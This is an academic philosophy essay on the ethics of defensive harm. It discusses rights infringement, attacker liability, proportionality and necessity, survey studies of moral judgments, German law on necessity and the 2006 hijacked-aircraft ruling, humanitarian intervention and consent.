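Helen Frowe, whom Gordon-Solmon and Pummer criticise, thinks that people almost always must act on a lesser-evil justification. If she is right, the rescuer wrongs either the five by standing still or the workman by turning the trolley. Gardner would accept this result because he thinks people sometimes ought to do what they cannot do. He argues that when a man who cannot swim watches someone drown, his horror reflects the fact that he ought to save a life he is unable to save. Many people would say that the man is horrified only because someone is dying and he cannot help. Anyone who agrees with them will find it harder to believe that a wrong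 can be unavoidable.

### Infringing and violating rights

A theory of rights could fill the gap in Gardner's argument, because a right belongs to someone. Thomson (1990) begins *The Realm of Rights* by noting that people tell each other not only that some act would be bad, or that they ought not to do it, but also "I have a right that you not do such and such." The oak has no such right, and the attacker has lost his, but the workman has one and has done nothing to lose it.

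Thomson's distinction between infringing and violating a right allows the workman to keep his right even if the rescuer may act against it. If turning the trolley is permissible, the rescuer infringes the right without violating it. So the workman can truthfully say that the rescuer acted against his right, but he can't infer that the rescuer should have done something else. (Thomson later came to think that the rescuer may not turn the trolley after all, in which case he would violate the right as well.)

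Critics suspect a contradiction here. If the workman has a right that the rescuer not turn the trolley, the rescuer has a duty not to turn it. But if the rescuer may turn it, he seems to have no duty not to. In that case nobody could have a right against a permissible act, and no right could be infringed without being violated.

The solution is to distinguish a duty to a particular person from a conclusion about what someone should do. Suppose a man owes his sister fifty pounds today, but spends his last fifty on a taxi to take an injured stranger to hospital. He was right to spend it, but he still failed to pay his sister on time. She can agree with his choice and still ask him to explain what happened to her money. The workman's milder complaint has the same form. He addresses it to the rescuer in particular, because a passer-by who watched the trolley turn had no such duty to him.

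Some of the disagreement with the closure view is therefore about words. A person could accept that the rescuer infringed the workman's right but reserve the word "wrong" for acts that nobody should do. If every breach of duty counts as a wrong, the rescuer has wronged the workman. The choice of label is unimportant, but it does matter whether the workman had a right when the trolley turned, and specificationists deny that he did.

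### Rights that never covered the case

Specificationism is the view that every right has limits built into it. Soriano's *Resolving Conflicts of Rights* contrasts Russ Shafer-Landau's version of this view with Thomson's account, on which rights compete with one another. On Shafer-Landau's account, the workman's right might forbid killing him for money or to save one other person, but it never covered killing him by turning a runaway trolley away from five people. The rescuer therefore did not infringe his right.

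The idea is natural for some rights. Freedom of speech does not include a right to blackmail people, and hardly anyone would say that convicting a blackmailer justifiably infringes his freedom of speech. Specificationists think the property right of someone who owns a mountain cabin is limited in a similar way. She may keep out hikers who want a pleasant place to eat lunch, but not a hiker who is freezing to death. On this view, a right never gives way once its limits are clear, whereas a right that others may infringe can look flimsy, because it seems to offer no protection when the pressure to infringe it is greatest.

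Specificationists have a good answer to the usual complaint that nobody could list all the exceptions to the right not to be killed, so nobody would know what rights they had. People can know most of what a right covers without knowing all of it, just as they can know roughly where a country lies without being able to draw its exact border.

Specificationists have a harder time showing what rights explain. To find out whether the workman's right covers the case, a judge has to weigh the five lives against his, along with anything else that bears on whether the rescuer may turn the trolley. Some specificationists accept that this is the same task as deciding when someone may override a right. But then the judge has to work out that turning the trolley is permissible before she can conclude that the workman has no right against it, so she can't use his lack of a right to explain why it is permissible.

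Specificationists can try to avoid this problem by holding that only other people's rights limit a right. The cabin owner's right would then end where the hiker's right to life began, and nobody would have to weigh anything. The trolley case is harder to explain this way. The five have a right that the rescuer not kill them, but he would not be killing them if he walked away. It is not clear that they have a right to be saved if saving them means killing the workman, and without such a right, nothing limits the workman's right.

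Specificationists also have trouble distinguishing the workman from the attacker in the grenade case. On their view, neither has a right against being killed in the circumstances. They can reply that the attacker lost his protection through what he did, and that killing the workman takes far more to justify. But both points concern what comes before the harm. If the workman survives with injuries, then on their view he still has no more of a complaint against the rescuer than a wounded attacker has against the intended victim who wounded him. Specificationists could say that the rescuer acquires a new duty to the workman by injuring him. But that duty is hard to explain if the workman had no right against the injury, and much easier to explain if he did.

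The comparison with the attacker seems to favour Thomson, and it strengthens Gardner's argument by showing who is owed the surviving duty. It doesn't refute the closure view, because someone who is sure that the rescuer has nothing to answer for can accept that the workman and the attacker are alike in this respect, though that is a lot to accept for the sake of a simpler theory.

### What people say when psychologists ask

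Gardner describes the closure view as the more common one. Psychologists have given people stories about harmful acts and asked whether the acts were wrong, permissible or blameworthy. Their results so far give little sign that ordinary people ever call a justified harm wrong without blaming the person who caused it.

O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, conducted an online survey asking 740 adults in the United States to rate fifteen acts, including turning a train onto a side track. Each participant saw only one of four words: "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". For half of the participants, "morally" preceded the word. They rated their agreement on a scale from 1 to 9, with 5 as neutral.

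Over all fifteen stories, the average was 5.81 for "wrong" and 5.45 for "blameworthy". People were slightly readier to call an act wrong than to blame someone for it, but they did not call acts wrong and then deny that they were blameworthy. When the side track was the first trolley story, it averaged 3.70 for "morally wrong" and 2.45 for "morally blameworthy". Without "morally", the difference was slightly reversed, with 2.98 for "wrong" and 3.30 for "blameworthy". All four averages are below 5, so on the whole people rejected both descriptions, as one would expect on the closure view. The order of the stories made more difference than the wording. The three trolley stories averaged 3.73 when the side track came first and 4.90 when it came last.

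Because each person saw only one word, O'Hara and colleagues could not tell whether anyone would have called the same act wrong but not blameworthy. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, had 660 people answer several questions about the same act. In each story, someone could commit a fairly small wrong to prevent a greater one. Participants gave harsher answers when asked whether the person should do it or whether it was the best thing to do than when asked about wrongness or blame.

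They also varied the legal information in the story. Average condemnation on a seven-point scale was 4.37 when the act carried a prison sentence, 3.90 when the story included no legal information, and 3.35 when the act was legal. The effect was almost twice as large for "impermissible" as for any other term. So when people say that a rescuer is permitted to turn a trolley, they may partly be guessing what a court would do.

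*Within your rights*, by Murray, Jiménez-Leal and Amaya, provides the clearest evidence that people distinguish wrongness from permissibility. It reports a series of experiments with 1,438 participants. In one experiment, 318 people judged acts such as refusing to change seats so that newlyweds could sit together on a plane, or mowing a lawn early on a Sunday. On 100-point scales, they placed the acts about 8 points towards "wrong" and 13 points towards "permissible".

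A later experiment with 237 people included stories about a woman who wakes in hospital connected to a stranger who will die if she unplugs herself, and a landowner who refuses to share his well in a drought. Participants rated the uncooperative choices about 8 points towards "wrong" and 23 points towards "permissible", and were undecided about blame. Of these studies, this one comes closest to finding a wrong without blame. But in two other experiments with much the same stories, people did blame the agents.

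These agents are not much like the rescuer. Most of them put their own convenience or safety first, and none harms one person to save several others. People's views about whether the agent had a right to act as she did predicted whether they called the act permissible, while their views about her character predicted whether they called it wrong. "Permissible but wrong" seems to have meant that she was within her rights but behaved badly, whereas Gardner's rescuer behaves well but breaches a duty. Murray and colleagues found no similar gap between how bad people thought an act was and whether they thought it permissible in dilemmas about sacrificing one person for others.

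Two other papers report results closer to the reverse of what Gardner's view might suggest. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) compared judgments of humans and robots in two online experiments with 316 people. Participants generally thought a human could permissibly sacrifice one person for the good of many, yet blamed him more for doing so than for doing nothing. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About* (Malle and Scheutz) reports the same difference in blame in three further studies of a choice between letting four people die and sacrificing one to save them.

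Cushman (2008) offers a possible explanation. He found that judgments of wrongness and permissibility depend mainly on what the agent wanted and believed, while blame and punishment also depend on whether he caused the harm. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026), a review of later research, still relies on his finding about wrongness. (Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal reverse Cushman's finding when they report it, so it does not support their results as they suggest.) The rescuer means well, which may be why people judge the act permissible, but he also causes a death, and they may blame him for it.

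The blame is harder to explain with the model of Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012). In their model, people first notice that an event has broken a norm and that an agent caused it. If they think he acted intentionally, they consider his reasons, and they blame him very little when those reasons justify what he did. This is close to Gardner's order, in which the breach comes first and the justification afterwards. But on this model, people who thought the sacrifice fully justified should not blame the agent more for it than for doing nothing. Perhaps some participants thought the sacrifice permissible but not the better choice.

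Research on children gives somewhat more support to the closure view. Jambon and Smetana (2014), in *Moral Complexity in Middle Childhood*, studied 76 children between five and eleven. Children of every age disapproved of ordinary harm, but the older ones were more forgiving when someone harmed another person to prevent an injury. Noh, Jambon and colleagues (2020), in *Children's Evaluations of Necessary Harm*, found that twelve-year-olds judged necessary physical harm less wrong than six- and nine-year-olds did, and more often mentioned the good the person had done. As children grow up, they seem to consider the reasons for an act when deciding how wrong it was, not only when deciding whom to blame. But the older children may still have thought the necessary harm was somewhat wrong.

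Kürthy and Sousa (2024), in *The deflationary model of harm and moral wrongdoing*, studied what makes people call a harmful act wrong. They gave 888 people one of two versions of a story. In one story, for example, a boxer hurt his opponent with either a legal or an illegal punch. People mostly called the harm wrong when they thought it unjust and not otherwise, and the two judgments correlated at 0.82 to 0.89. A specificationist might welcome this, since a boxer has no right not to be hit with a legal punch. But boxers agree to fight, so the result may not apply to the workman, who did not agree to anything.

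Surveys of this kind can show how people use the word "wrong". If most people use it in the closure view's sense, Gardner cannot claim the support of ordinary usage, but he has never claimed it. He thinks the prevalent view is mistaken about what happens to a duty when something outweighs it, and a survey can't settle whether he is right. People can also disagree about the trolley without having a special theory of wrongdoing. *Sidetracked by trolleys*, an article on research of this kind, suggests that most people would push a man off a footbridge to save a thousand others, and that those who refuse to do it for five may simply set a higher threshold.

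Whether the act was wrong is also a different question from whether the rescuer wronged the workman. Someone who thinks that turning the trolley was not wrong might still think that the workman had a right not to have it turned on him, or that the rescuer should go to the hospital and explain himself. A better test would be to tell people that the rescuer made the right choice, then ask them whether he wronged the workman, whether he owes the workman an explanation that a passer-by does not, and whether they blame him.

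## Who suffers the harm: attackers, bystanders and the people being protected

A single defensive act can harm several people who have different complaints about it. Suppose Andy is trying to kill Victor, and a passer-by saves Victor by throwing a grenade. The blast kills Andy, breaks the leg of Billy, a bystander, and deafens Victor in one ear. On the usual view, the passer-by did not wrong Andy but did infringe Billy's right, so she needs a far better reason for breaking Billy's leg than for killing Andy. Whether she wronged Victor may depend on what he wanted and how much she improved his chances of survival.

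### What makes an attacker liable

The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law*, starts from a moral presumption against harming anyone. Several justifications that can overcome it depend on what the person harmed has done. One is desert, since most people think a culpable wrongdoer can deserve to suffer. Liability differs because, on McMahan's account, it depends on what the harm will achieve. Andy may deserve to go to prison next year, but he is liable to the grenade today only because it will stop him from killing Victor.

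In *Justifying Harm*, Rodin (2011) treats liability as a comparison between the people in a conflict. Andy is responsible for an unjust attack and Victor is not, so if one of them has to suffer, it should be Andy. Other people's interests do not change this. If Andy were a surgeon and five patients would die without him, Rodin thinks he would still be liable, even though killing him would no longer be the lesser evil. The patients would have reason to object to the killing, but Andy would not.

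An attacker is liable only to a certain amount of harm. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Angela is about to slap Victoria for spilling tomato juice on her carpet, and Victoria can stop her only with a flamethrower. Angela is in the wrong, but she is not liable to be burned to death over a slap. McMahan calls this limit narrow proportionality. If Victoria uses the flamethrower, both women have acted wrongly, but Victoria's wrong is much worse.

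The threat does not have to be harmful. Rodin imagines a financial agent who is about to make a risk-free profit for his client through a trade she has forbidden. She may inflict some harm on him to stop the trade, because it would violate her right. This suggests that the agent is liable because of the wrong he is about to do her, whether or not it would leave her worse off. Joseph Bowen and James Goodrich go further and argue that a person can be liable for any impermissible threat, even one that would wrong nobody in particular, such as cruelty to animals if animals have no rights.

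It is harder to say who is liable when the threat is less deliberate than Andy's. Philosophers test their theories on three other cases.

- A homeowner has heard that a murderer has escaped from prison. His innocent identical twin, whose car has broken down, rings her doorbell, and she aims a shotgun at him.
- A careful driver, whose car is in good order, loses control of it through no fault of her own. She will kill a pedestrian unless he blows up the car with her inside.
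- The wind blows a woman down a well. She will crush a man who is trapped at the bottom unless he destroys her with a ray gun, and his body would break her fall.

The four main accounts of liability give different verdicts.

| Account | Jealous attacker | Mistaken homeowner | Careful driver | Falling woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Liable | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Moral status | Liable | Liable | Not liable | Not liable |
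| Responsibility | Liable | Liable | Liable | Not liable |
| Causal | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |

Kimberly Ferzan defends the culpability account, on which only people who are at fault for an unjust threat are liable. The homeowner acts reasonably on her evidence, so she is not liable, and the innocent twin would need some other justification for shooting her to save his life. Many people find this account too strict.

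On Thomson's causal account, the falling woman has no right to kill the man in the well, so she has a duty not to kill him and will breach it when she lands. Critics object that a falling stone has no right to kill anyone either, yet it breaches no duty. Thomson can answer that only moral agents have duties. She has more trouble with a man who innocently blocks the only escape from a fire. If someone who blocks the exit out of malice is liable to be harmed, and fault makes no difference, then the innocent man should be liable too, but Thomson thinks it would be wrong to harm him.

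McMahan and Michael Otsuka defend the responsibility account. In Otsuka's version, a person is responsible if she is of sound mind, controls her actions and knows they are dangerous. The driver meets these conditions because everyone knows driving carries some risk. Unlike the falling woman, she took a small risk with other people's safety, so it is fairer for her to bear the loss than for the pedestrian to bear it.

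Jonathan Quong's moral status account rests on how the threatener treats the victim. The homeowner treats the twin as if the twin had no right against being shot, when he does. Quong thinks the driver makes no such mistake, because careful driving benefits people enough to justify its risks and nobody has a right that others refrain from it.

### The careful driver

The driver is the hardest case because she has done so little. McMahan has to distinguish her from a man whose phone a terrorist has secretly wired to a bomb, so that his next call will kill someone. He thinks the caller is not liable, because the caller had no reason to suspect that phoning was dangerous. But there is a tiny chance that any phone is wired to a bomb, and the chance that a well-kept car will kill someone on a given trip is also tiny. It seems strange that a small difference between two small probabilities should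 decide whether someone has lost her right to life.

Seth Lazar adds that the pedestrian also knew that cars sometimes go out of control, and chose to walk beside the road. If both took a small risk, it might be fairer to toss a coin. McMahan would reply that the driver's choice contributed more to the danger, and he thinks even a slight difference in responsibility can determine who bears an indivisible harm. That principle is a reasonable way to decide who pays for a broken window, but it is much less convincing as a reason to think that killing the driver does not wrong her.

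If the driver is liable, the wrong lies with her even though she is not to blame, because she was about to breach a duty to the pedestrian. If she is not liable, the pedestrian infringes her right by killing her. Her death isn't the lesser evil either, since one person dies whatever he does. Some philosophers, including Quong, think he may still be justified, because people may give their own lives extra weight and this sometimes permits them to harm someone who is not liable. On this view, the driver may also defend herself against the pedestrian. But a stranger who cares equally about both would not have this justification for killing the driver.

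This permission is hard to limit. If the pedestrian may kill an innocent driver because his own life matters more to him, it is unclear why a starving man may not eat a baby. Quong and Lazar have proposed extra principles to rule out such cases, but their theories still give surprising answers in many others.

People who merely contribute to an attack are also hard to classify. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man holds his victim down in a bathtub and offers $20 to anyone who will help drown him. Each of 110 helpers pours in a litre of water, although 100 litres would be enough. No single helper makes a difference, yet it seems the victim may kill one of them if that is his only way to escape. Rodin considers a voter who helps elect a sheriff because he has promised to kill the mayor. Rodin doubts that the mayor may kill the voter to save himself, even though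 the voter wanted him dead. He thinks it matters that people in a conspiracy or a chain of command act on a shared plan, whereas a voter and an official are more loosely connected.

### One death against one, two or five

Because Billy has done nothing to make himself liable, a defender who harms him needs a lesser-evil justification, which has to pass the stricter test that McMahan calls wide proportionality. In Rodin's example, a man running to save an infant at the edge of a precipice knocks over a bystander and bruises his ribs. The rescuer is justified because the infant's life matters so much more than the bruises, but he still owes the bystander an apology or compensation.

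The difference between attackers and bystanders becomes very large when the harm is death. A defender may kill one attacker to save one victim. But suppose she can save people only in a way that also kills one bystander. If she saves one person, the killing is wrong, because there is no net gain in lives to weigh against the bystander's right. If she saves two, the net gain is one life, which most philosophers who accept lesser-evil justifications would still think too small. If she saves five, as in the trolley case, most people think she may act.

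A simple calculation shows how a right could produce this pattern. Suppose each life saved counts as one, and a bystander's death counts as three because he has a right against it. Saving five people would then justify his death, but saving one or two would not. If his death counted as one, saving two would be enough, and if it counted as six, even saving five would not be. The weight of three is only an illustration, since philosophers have not settled on a ratio.

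The weight probably also depends on how the bystander dies. Many people think it is harder to justify seizing a man as a human shield than turning a danger towards him, even if the same number of people survive, because only the shield is useful to the defender. Rodin suggests that people are extremely reluctant to accept an intentional killing as the lesser evil because no one can compensate the victim for his life. He thinks the same consideration may require stricter limits on the civilian deaths armies cause as a side effect.

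He sees some overlap between the two justifications. He lists fourteen factors that affect liability, eight about the person who poses the threat and six about the defender. They include how great each harm is, how likely it is, and whether someone intends it. He argues that all fourteen also matter to lesser-evil justifications. But he assesses liability separately for each attacker, whereas he determines the lesser evil by adding up the harms to everyone.

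This affects how many attackers a defender may kill. McMahan imagines 500 soldiers who have wrongly imprisoned ten people. It seems wrong to kill all 500 to free the ten, even if each soldier, considered alone, would be liable to be killed for it. McMahan's solution is that each soldier bears too small a share of the responsibility for the imprisonment to be liable. Rodin thinks the soldiers are liable but that 500 deaths are too great an evil, even if each counts for less than an innocent person's. His explanation fits better with the drowning in the bathtub, where dividing the responsibility among 110 helpers would leave none of them liable to be killed. It also implies that killing all the soldiers could be impermissible without wronging any of them.

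### Whether the workman may fight back

Suppose the workman sees the rescuer reach for the switch and has a grenade. If he throws it, he will kill the rescuer and destroy the switch, and the trolley will kill the five. Many people feel that he may defend himself, although six people would then die instead of one.

Uwe Steinhoff and several others think that the rescuer is liable because he is about to inflict a harm to which the workman is not liable. On their view, the rescuer's good reason makes no difference. Rodin likewise holds that a justified infringement of a right can make someone liable. Supporters of this position often point out that people usually owe compensation for justified harms, which suggests that the victim had a claim against the harm. But a claim to compensation does not always include a claim to prevent the harm. For example, homeowners receive compensation when the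 state demolishes their houses for a road, yet they may not fight off the demolition crew.

Suppose a rescuer is about to save five people by turning a trolley towards a workman, who will be killed. McMahan holds that someone who is justified in causing harm isn't liable to be harmed in defense. The workman therefore may not kill the rescuer, but he may jam the switch by remote control if that directly harms nobody else. Quong agrees that the rescuer isn't liable, but thinks the workman may kill him because people may give their own lives extra weight, at least when killing the rescuer doesn't prevent the rescue of the five. Frowe thinks the rescuer must turn the trolley, and that morality can't require one person to save the five while permitting another to stop him. She therefore allows the workman neither option.

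Frowe's argument depends on its first step, that turning the trolley is required. If turning it is optional, as Gordon-Solmon and Pummer hold, there is no contradiction in also permitting the workman to jam the switch. Killing the rescuer with a grenade is harder to defend. The rescuer is as innocent as the workman, so any extra weight given to the workman's right should also be given to the rescuer's. The extra weight Quong lets people give their own lives may be enough to permit the workman to throw the grenade, but it would not permit a stranger to throw it for him. If the rescuer were liable, a stranger could presumably throw it too.

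### Damage to property in German law

German law distinguishes between property that causes a danger and property that is merely useful for averting one. Rodin imagines that a neighbour's faulty watering system is about to do $100 of damage to someone's carpet, and thinks the carpet's owner may do $100 of damage to the system to prevent it. Section 228 of the German Civil Code, which covers defensive necessity in the narrower German sense, would permit this. It allows anyone to damage or destroy a thing to avert a danger it poses, if the damage is necessary and not out of proportion to the danger. The person who does so owes compensation only if the danger was their own fault.

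Suppose the carpet's owner can stop the water only by ruining a second neighbour's $100 tarpaulin, which has nothing to do with the leak. Section 904 applies instead, and it requires the threatened damage to be disproportionately great compared with the damage to the tarpaulin. A $100 carpet is no longer enough, though a $10,000 piano might be. If the test is met, the second neighbour may not stop him from using the tarpaulin, but can claim compensation. De la Durantaye (2014) points out in *Of Ships and Storms, and Damaged Docks* that the Code does not specify who has to pay, which could be the person who used the tarpaulin or the person whose property he saved.

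The two sections resemble narrow and wide proportionality, except that section 228 does not require anyone to be responsible for the danger. The first neighbour has to accept the damage even if they maintained the watering system perfectly. This is close to Thomson's causal account, and it seems fair for property, because someone who enjoys the benefits of owning a thing can be expected to bear its risks. It doesn't follow that the falling woman is liable, because she does not own her body as a neighbour owns a watering system, and both sections apply only to things. Section 227 covers defence against people and requires a present unlawful assault.

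### The hijacked airliner

In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a small aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank unless he could make a telephone call to the United States. He was confused and acting alone, and he landed once the authorities had met his demands. After this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001, the German parliament passed a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down an aircraft, but only if someone meant to use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop him. Four lawyers, a patent attorney and a flight captain challenged the law as frequent air travellers.

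The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared the provision void. The judges held that shooting down an aircraft with innocent people on board would violate their right to life and their dignity. The hijackers have already treated the passengers as objects, and the state would do the same by killing them to save others.

The government's side made several arguments that would appeal to someone looking for the lesser evil. It argued that people who board an aircraft accept that the state may shoot it down in an emergency, which the judges called an "entirely preposterous fiction". It also argued that the passengers are doomed anyway. The judges answered that a life has the same protection however short it is likely to be, and that nobody on the ground could be sure the passengers were doomed. Associations representing pilots and cabin crew had testified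 that communication from a hijacked aircraft is unreliable and that the situation on board can change within seconds. The state also has a duty to protect the people on the ground, but the judges held that it may use only constitutional means to do so.

The judges took a different view of an aircraft carrying only attackers. An attacker has chosen what he is doing, and holding him responsible for the consequences respects him as a person who makes choices. He can also save himself at any time by turning away, or show that he is harmless by obeying a warning. If doubts about his intentions remain, it is fair for him to bear the risk. This reasoning is very close to the responsibility account of liability. The judges still struck down the whole provision, because the constitution did not allow the federal government to use military weapons for this purpose.

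The ruling is much stricter than the moral theories that permit turning the trolley. Suppose an airliner with 100 passengers is about to hit a stadium with 50,000 spectators. Shooting it down would take a few minutes of life from the passengers and save far more people, so wide proportionality would seem to allow it. The judges' description of the passengers as a means to save others is also open to question, because the fighter pilot does not need the passengers for anything and would much prefer the aircraft to be empty. In this respect the passengers are more like the workman than like a human shield.

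The judges make a stronger argument when they object to a law that decides in advance that the state may kill innocent people on incomplete information. They ruled only that parliament may not authorise such killings or declare them lawful. They expressly left open how criminal law should treat a minister who gave the order anyway. As in the Israeli judgment on interrogation, a person might have a defence afterwards for an act that no one could authorise beforehand. Even so, the judges rejected the idea that saving enough other people can make it lawful to kill the passengers.

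### Harming people in order to protect them

Unlike the airline passengers, who would have gained nothing from the missile, people who live under a murderous regime may gain a great deal from a foreign intervention, even one that also endangers them. McMahan's chapter *Humanitarian intervention, consent, and proportionality* (2009) begins with the 1994 massacre in Rwanda, when the Clinton administration, afraid of losing American lives and votes, worked against efforts to stop the killing. McMahan accepts that some violence can be stopped only by force, but bombs that stop a militia can also kill the people it was threatening.

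McMahan and Gerhard Øverland argue that people who can expect to benefit from an intervention have weaker protection against its side effects than bystanders do. Suppose a militia will kill 300 of a town's 1,000 residents if no one intervenes. An intervention would reduce that number to 50, but its bombs would kill 30 other residents. As far as anyone can tell beforehand, it would lower each resident's risk of death from 30 per cent to 8 per cent. Someone in a peaceful village across the border who faced a 3 per cent risk from the same bombs would get no benefit in return, and so seems to have a stronger complaint than the residents.

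Eggert calls this view the "Beneficiary Principle" and rejects it, arguing that neither liability nor the lesser evil can support it. The townspeople do not become liable by needing rescue. A lesser-evil justification must start from the right of the person who dies, and it is not obvious why a resident's right should be weaker than a villager's. A bomb may also kill a resident whom the militia would never have found. She had good prospects when the aircraft took off, but she did not benefit from the intervention.

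Expected benefit may still matter as evidence of what people would agree to. It is much more realistic to presume that the residents would accept the bombing than that airline passengers would accept a missile, because the bombing greatly improves each resident's chances. If they actually consent, they give up part of their complaint about the risk, just as a patient does before a dangerous operation. But presumed consent is a substitute for asking, and it is a poor one when there is time to ask. (A developer that builds a dangerous technology to protect the public would also be exposing people whom it had not asked.)

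### People who refuse to be defended

Several philosophers think a defender may not act for someone who validly refuses her help, but their explanations imply different answers about who is wronged if she does. Suppose Victor, for religious reasons, tells the passer-by not to use the grenade, and she throws it anyway.

- Cécile Fabre holds that the right to use force against Andy belongs first to Victor. The passer-by may use it only if he transfers it to her, and he has not.
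- David Clark argues that Victor can restore Andy's right not to be harmed by refusing protection. The passer-by then wrongs Andy, even though Andy is trying to commit murder.
- Jonathan Parry, in *Defensive Harm Consent and Intervention*, relies on the idea that nobody may act for another person's good against his will. The passer-by therefore can't count the benefit to Victor as a reason for harming Andy.

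Clark's conclusion is the most surprising, since Andy seems to have no grounds to complain that his victim refused help. An opponent of the consent requirement can also say that Victor's life has value for other people, who may have their own reasons to prevent a murder. Those reasons would have to be strong enough to justify killing Andy without appeal to Victor's interests, and Parry doubts that they are. Bowen, in *Humanitarian Intervention, Other-Defense, and Consent*, discusses a narrower requirement, on which a defender needs consent only if her help puts the person she is defending at risk. On that version, Victor's refusal matters because the grenade might injure him, and it would not matter if the defender could stop Andy without endangering Victor.

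Groups of victims rarely agree on whether they want to be defended. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a man is beating his five adult children. Four refuse help and one wants it. Most people think a neighbour may use force against the father, so a majority can't refuse on behalf of everyone. McMahan and Frowe, among others, conclude that refusals hardly matter once one victim wants help. Bowen thinks refusals still matter and that a defender needs a principle for combining the victims' different answers.

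Parry proposes that a defender should leave out the benefit to anyone who refuses defence and ask whether the rest is enough to justify the harm. Protecting the one willing child is enough to justify force against the father, because he is liable. The result changes when a bystander is at risk. Suppose an attacker is sawing through the cable of a lift with five people inside, and a rescuer can kill him only with a grenade that will also kill a bystander. If saving five people justifies the bystander's death but saving four does not, a single refusal makes the rescue impermissible. Critics object that this gives one person a veto over the lives of four others. But the rescue was barely justified to begin with, because all five lives were needed to outweigh the bystander's right.

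The same method applies to the town, where the bombs also endanger the people who refuse the intervention. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 residents refuse, and that everyone faces the same risks as before. Among the 800 who want the intervention, the militia would kill 200 fewer people and the bombs would kill 24, a net gain of 176 lives. The bombs would also kill about 6 of those who refused, and the net gain is probably enough to justify those deaths. If 900 refused, the net gain among the other 100 would be only 22 lives, while the bombs would kill about 27 of those who refused.

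## Whether the harm was needed, and what a mistaken belief changes

Suppose the army that saved most of the town's residents could have driven off the militia with half as many bombs. About 15 of the 30 people its bombs killed would then have lived. The families of those 15 have a complaint even if the intervention saved hundreds of lives and every resident had agreed to it, because the 15 deaths made nobody safer. The necessity condition rules out such harm, and anyone applying it has to compare what the defender did with what she could have done instead.

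### How to compare the options

A man with a knife is trying to kill a woman. She can shoot him dead, which stops 95% of such attacks, or break his arm with an iron bar, which stops 90%. Whether she needs to kill him depends on how effective the milder option has to be. If it has to be as effective as shooting, she may kill him to raise her chance of stopping him by five percentage points, or even by a tenth of a point. If it only has to work sometimes, she may not shoot him, but she may not use the bar either if something milder, such as pleading with him, occasionally works.

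Seth Lazar offers a better test in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012). The defender compares the option she prefers with each milder one, and she may choose it only if the extra protection it gives the victim justifies the extra risk it imposes on the attacker. Lazar weights the harms morally, so that an injury to a guilty attacker counts for less than the same injury to an innocent person. He also judges the options by the evidence available to the defender, as a reasonable person would assess it.

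The table shows what would happen in 100 such attacks, with running away as a third option. It assumes that an attack kills the victim unless she stops or escapes it, and that a failed defence does the attacker no harm.

| Option | Victims who survive | Victims who die | Harm to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot to kill | 95 | 5 | 95 deaths |
| Break an arm | 90 | 10 | 90 broken arms |
| Run away | 70 | 30 | None |

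Breaking an arm is easy to justify over running away, because it saves 20 more victims for 90 broken arms, or four and a half arms per life. Shooting saves five more victims than breaking an arm does, but it kills 95 attackers, or 19 for each extra victim saved. If we ignore the broken arms that shooting avoids, shooting passes Lazar's test only if an attacker's life counts for less than about a nineteenth of his victim's.

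Lazar's account does not specify that weight, and people will disagree about it. Those who think a murderer's life counts for almost nothing compared with his victim's will say the woman may shoot, while those who think it counts for a tenth as much will say she should use the bar and accept the additional risk. The answer also depends on the attacker. The homeowner who mistakes an innocent twin for an escaped murderer is acting reasonably, so her life should count for much more than the knifeman's. If the twin had the same two options, he would have to break her arm rather than shoot her.

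Although it may seem unfair to ask an innocent woman to bear any extra risk for the sake of a man who is trying to kill her, most people seem to give his life some weight. Suppose the bar failed only once more per thousand uses than the gun. About 950 attackers would then have to die to save one more victim, and most people would think that excessive.

People don't calculate probabilities while someone is attacking them with a knife, and courts make allowances for that. In 1921, Justice Holmes wrote for the US Supreme Court that "detached reflection cannot be demanded in the presence of an uplifted knife." An army with a week to choose its targets can't claim the same allowance.

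Philosophers also disagree about who is wronged when a defender does more harm than she needs to. Suppose the woman knows that she could stop the man by locking a door, but shoots him anyway. McMahan holds that nobody is liable to unnecessary harm, so on his view she wrongs the attacker. Awkwardly, this means a would-be murderer might be allowed to fight back because his victim has overreacted. Helen Frowe avoids that result by treating necessity as a separate limit on what a defender may do. On her view, the man can still be liable to be killed even though the woman is not permitted to kill him. But then it is hard to say whose complaint makes the killing wrong. If the man had dropped the knife and put up his hands, it would be natural to say the complaint was his.

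### Whether the danger must be imminent

Many legal systems also require the danger to be imminent, meaning about to happen. The Supreme Court of Canada included this in its test for necessity. The usual explanation is that imminence is evidence that the harm is needed. If an attack is a month away, the victim has time to call the police or leave town, and the attacker may change his mind.

The American criminal lawyer Paul Robinson devised a case in which defensive force is necessary before the threatened harm is imminent. A kidnapper tells his captive that he will kill him in a week. The kidnapper brings food every morning, and each visit gives the captive a chance to kill him and escape. The captive's death is not imminent on the first morning, but he has nothing to gain by waiting for the seventh. If imminence is only evidence of necessity, the captive may act at once, because he has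 better evidence. The Model Penal Code's rule on self-defence moves in this direction by requiring that the defensive force be immediately necessary, rather than that the attack be imminent. The Israeli Supreme Court reasoned similarly about a bomb that might not explode for days.

This issue decided *State v. Norman* (1989), a well-known North Carolina case. Judy Norman's husband had beaten and threatened her for years, and she shot him while he slept. The state's Supreme Court held that the jurors did not have to consider self-defence, because a sleeping man was not an imminent threat. A court that treated imminence as evidence of necessity would have had to ask what else she could have done. She had already turned to the police and social services without getting effective protection. Such a court might still have ruled against her, but it would have needed to show that some other option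 was good enough.

Kimberly Ferzan gives a different reason why imminence matters. An attack that has begun shows that the other person is an aggressor, whereas a prediction shows only that he might become one. A defender who kills because of a prediction may therefore kill someone who has done nothing to lose his rights. This is a good reason to distrust preventive killing, but it is an argument about liability. The kidnapper has already wronged his captive, and Norman's husband had attacked her many times, so both men had shown themselves to be aggressors long before they were killed.

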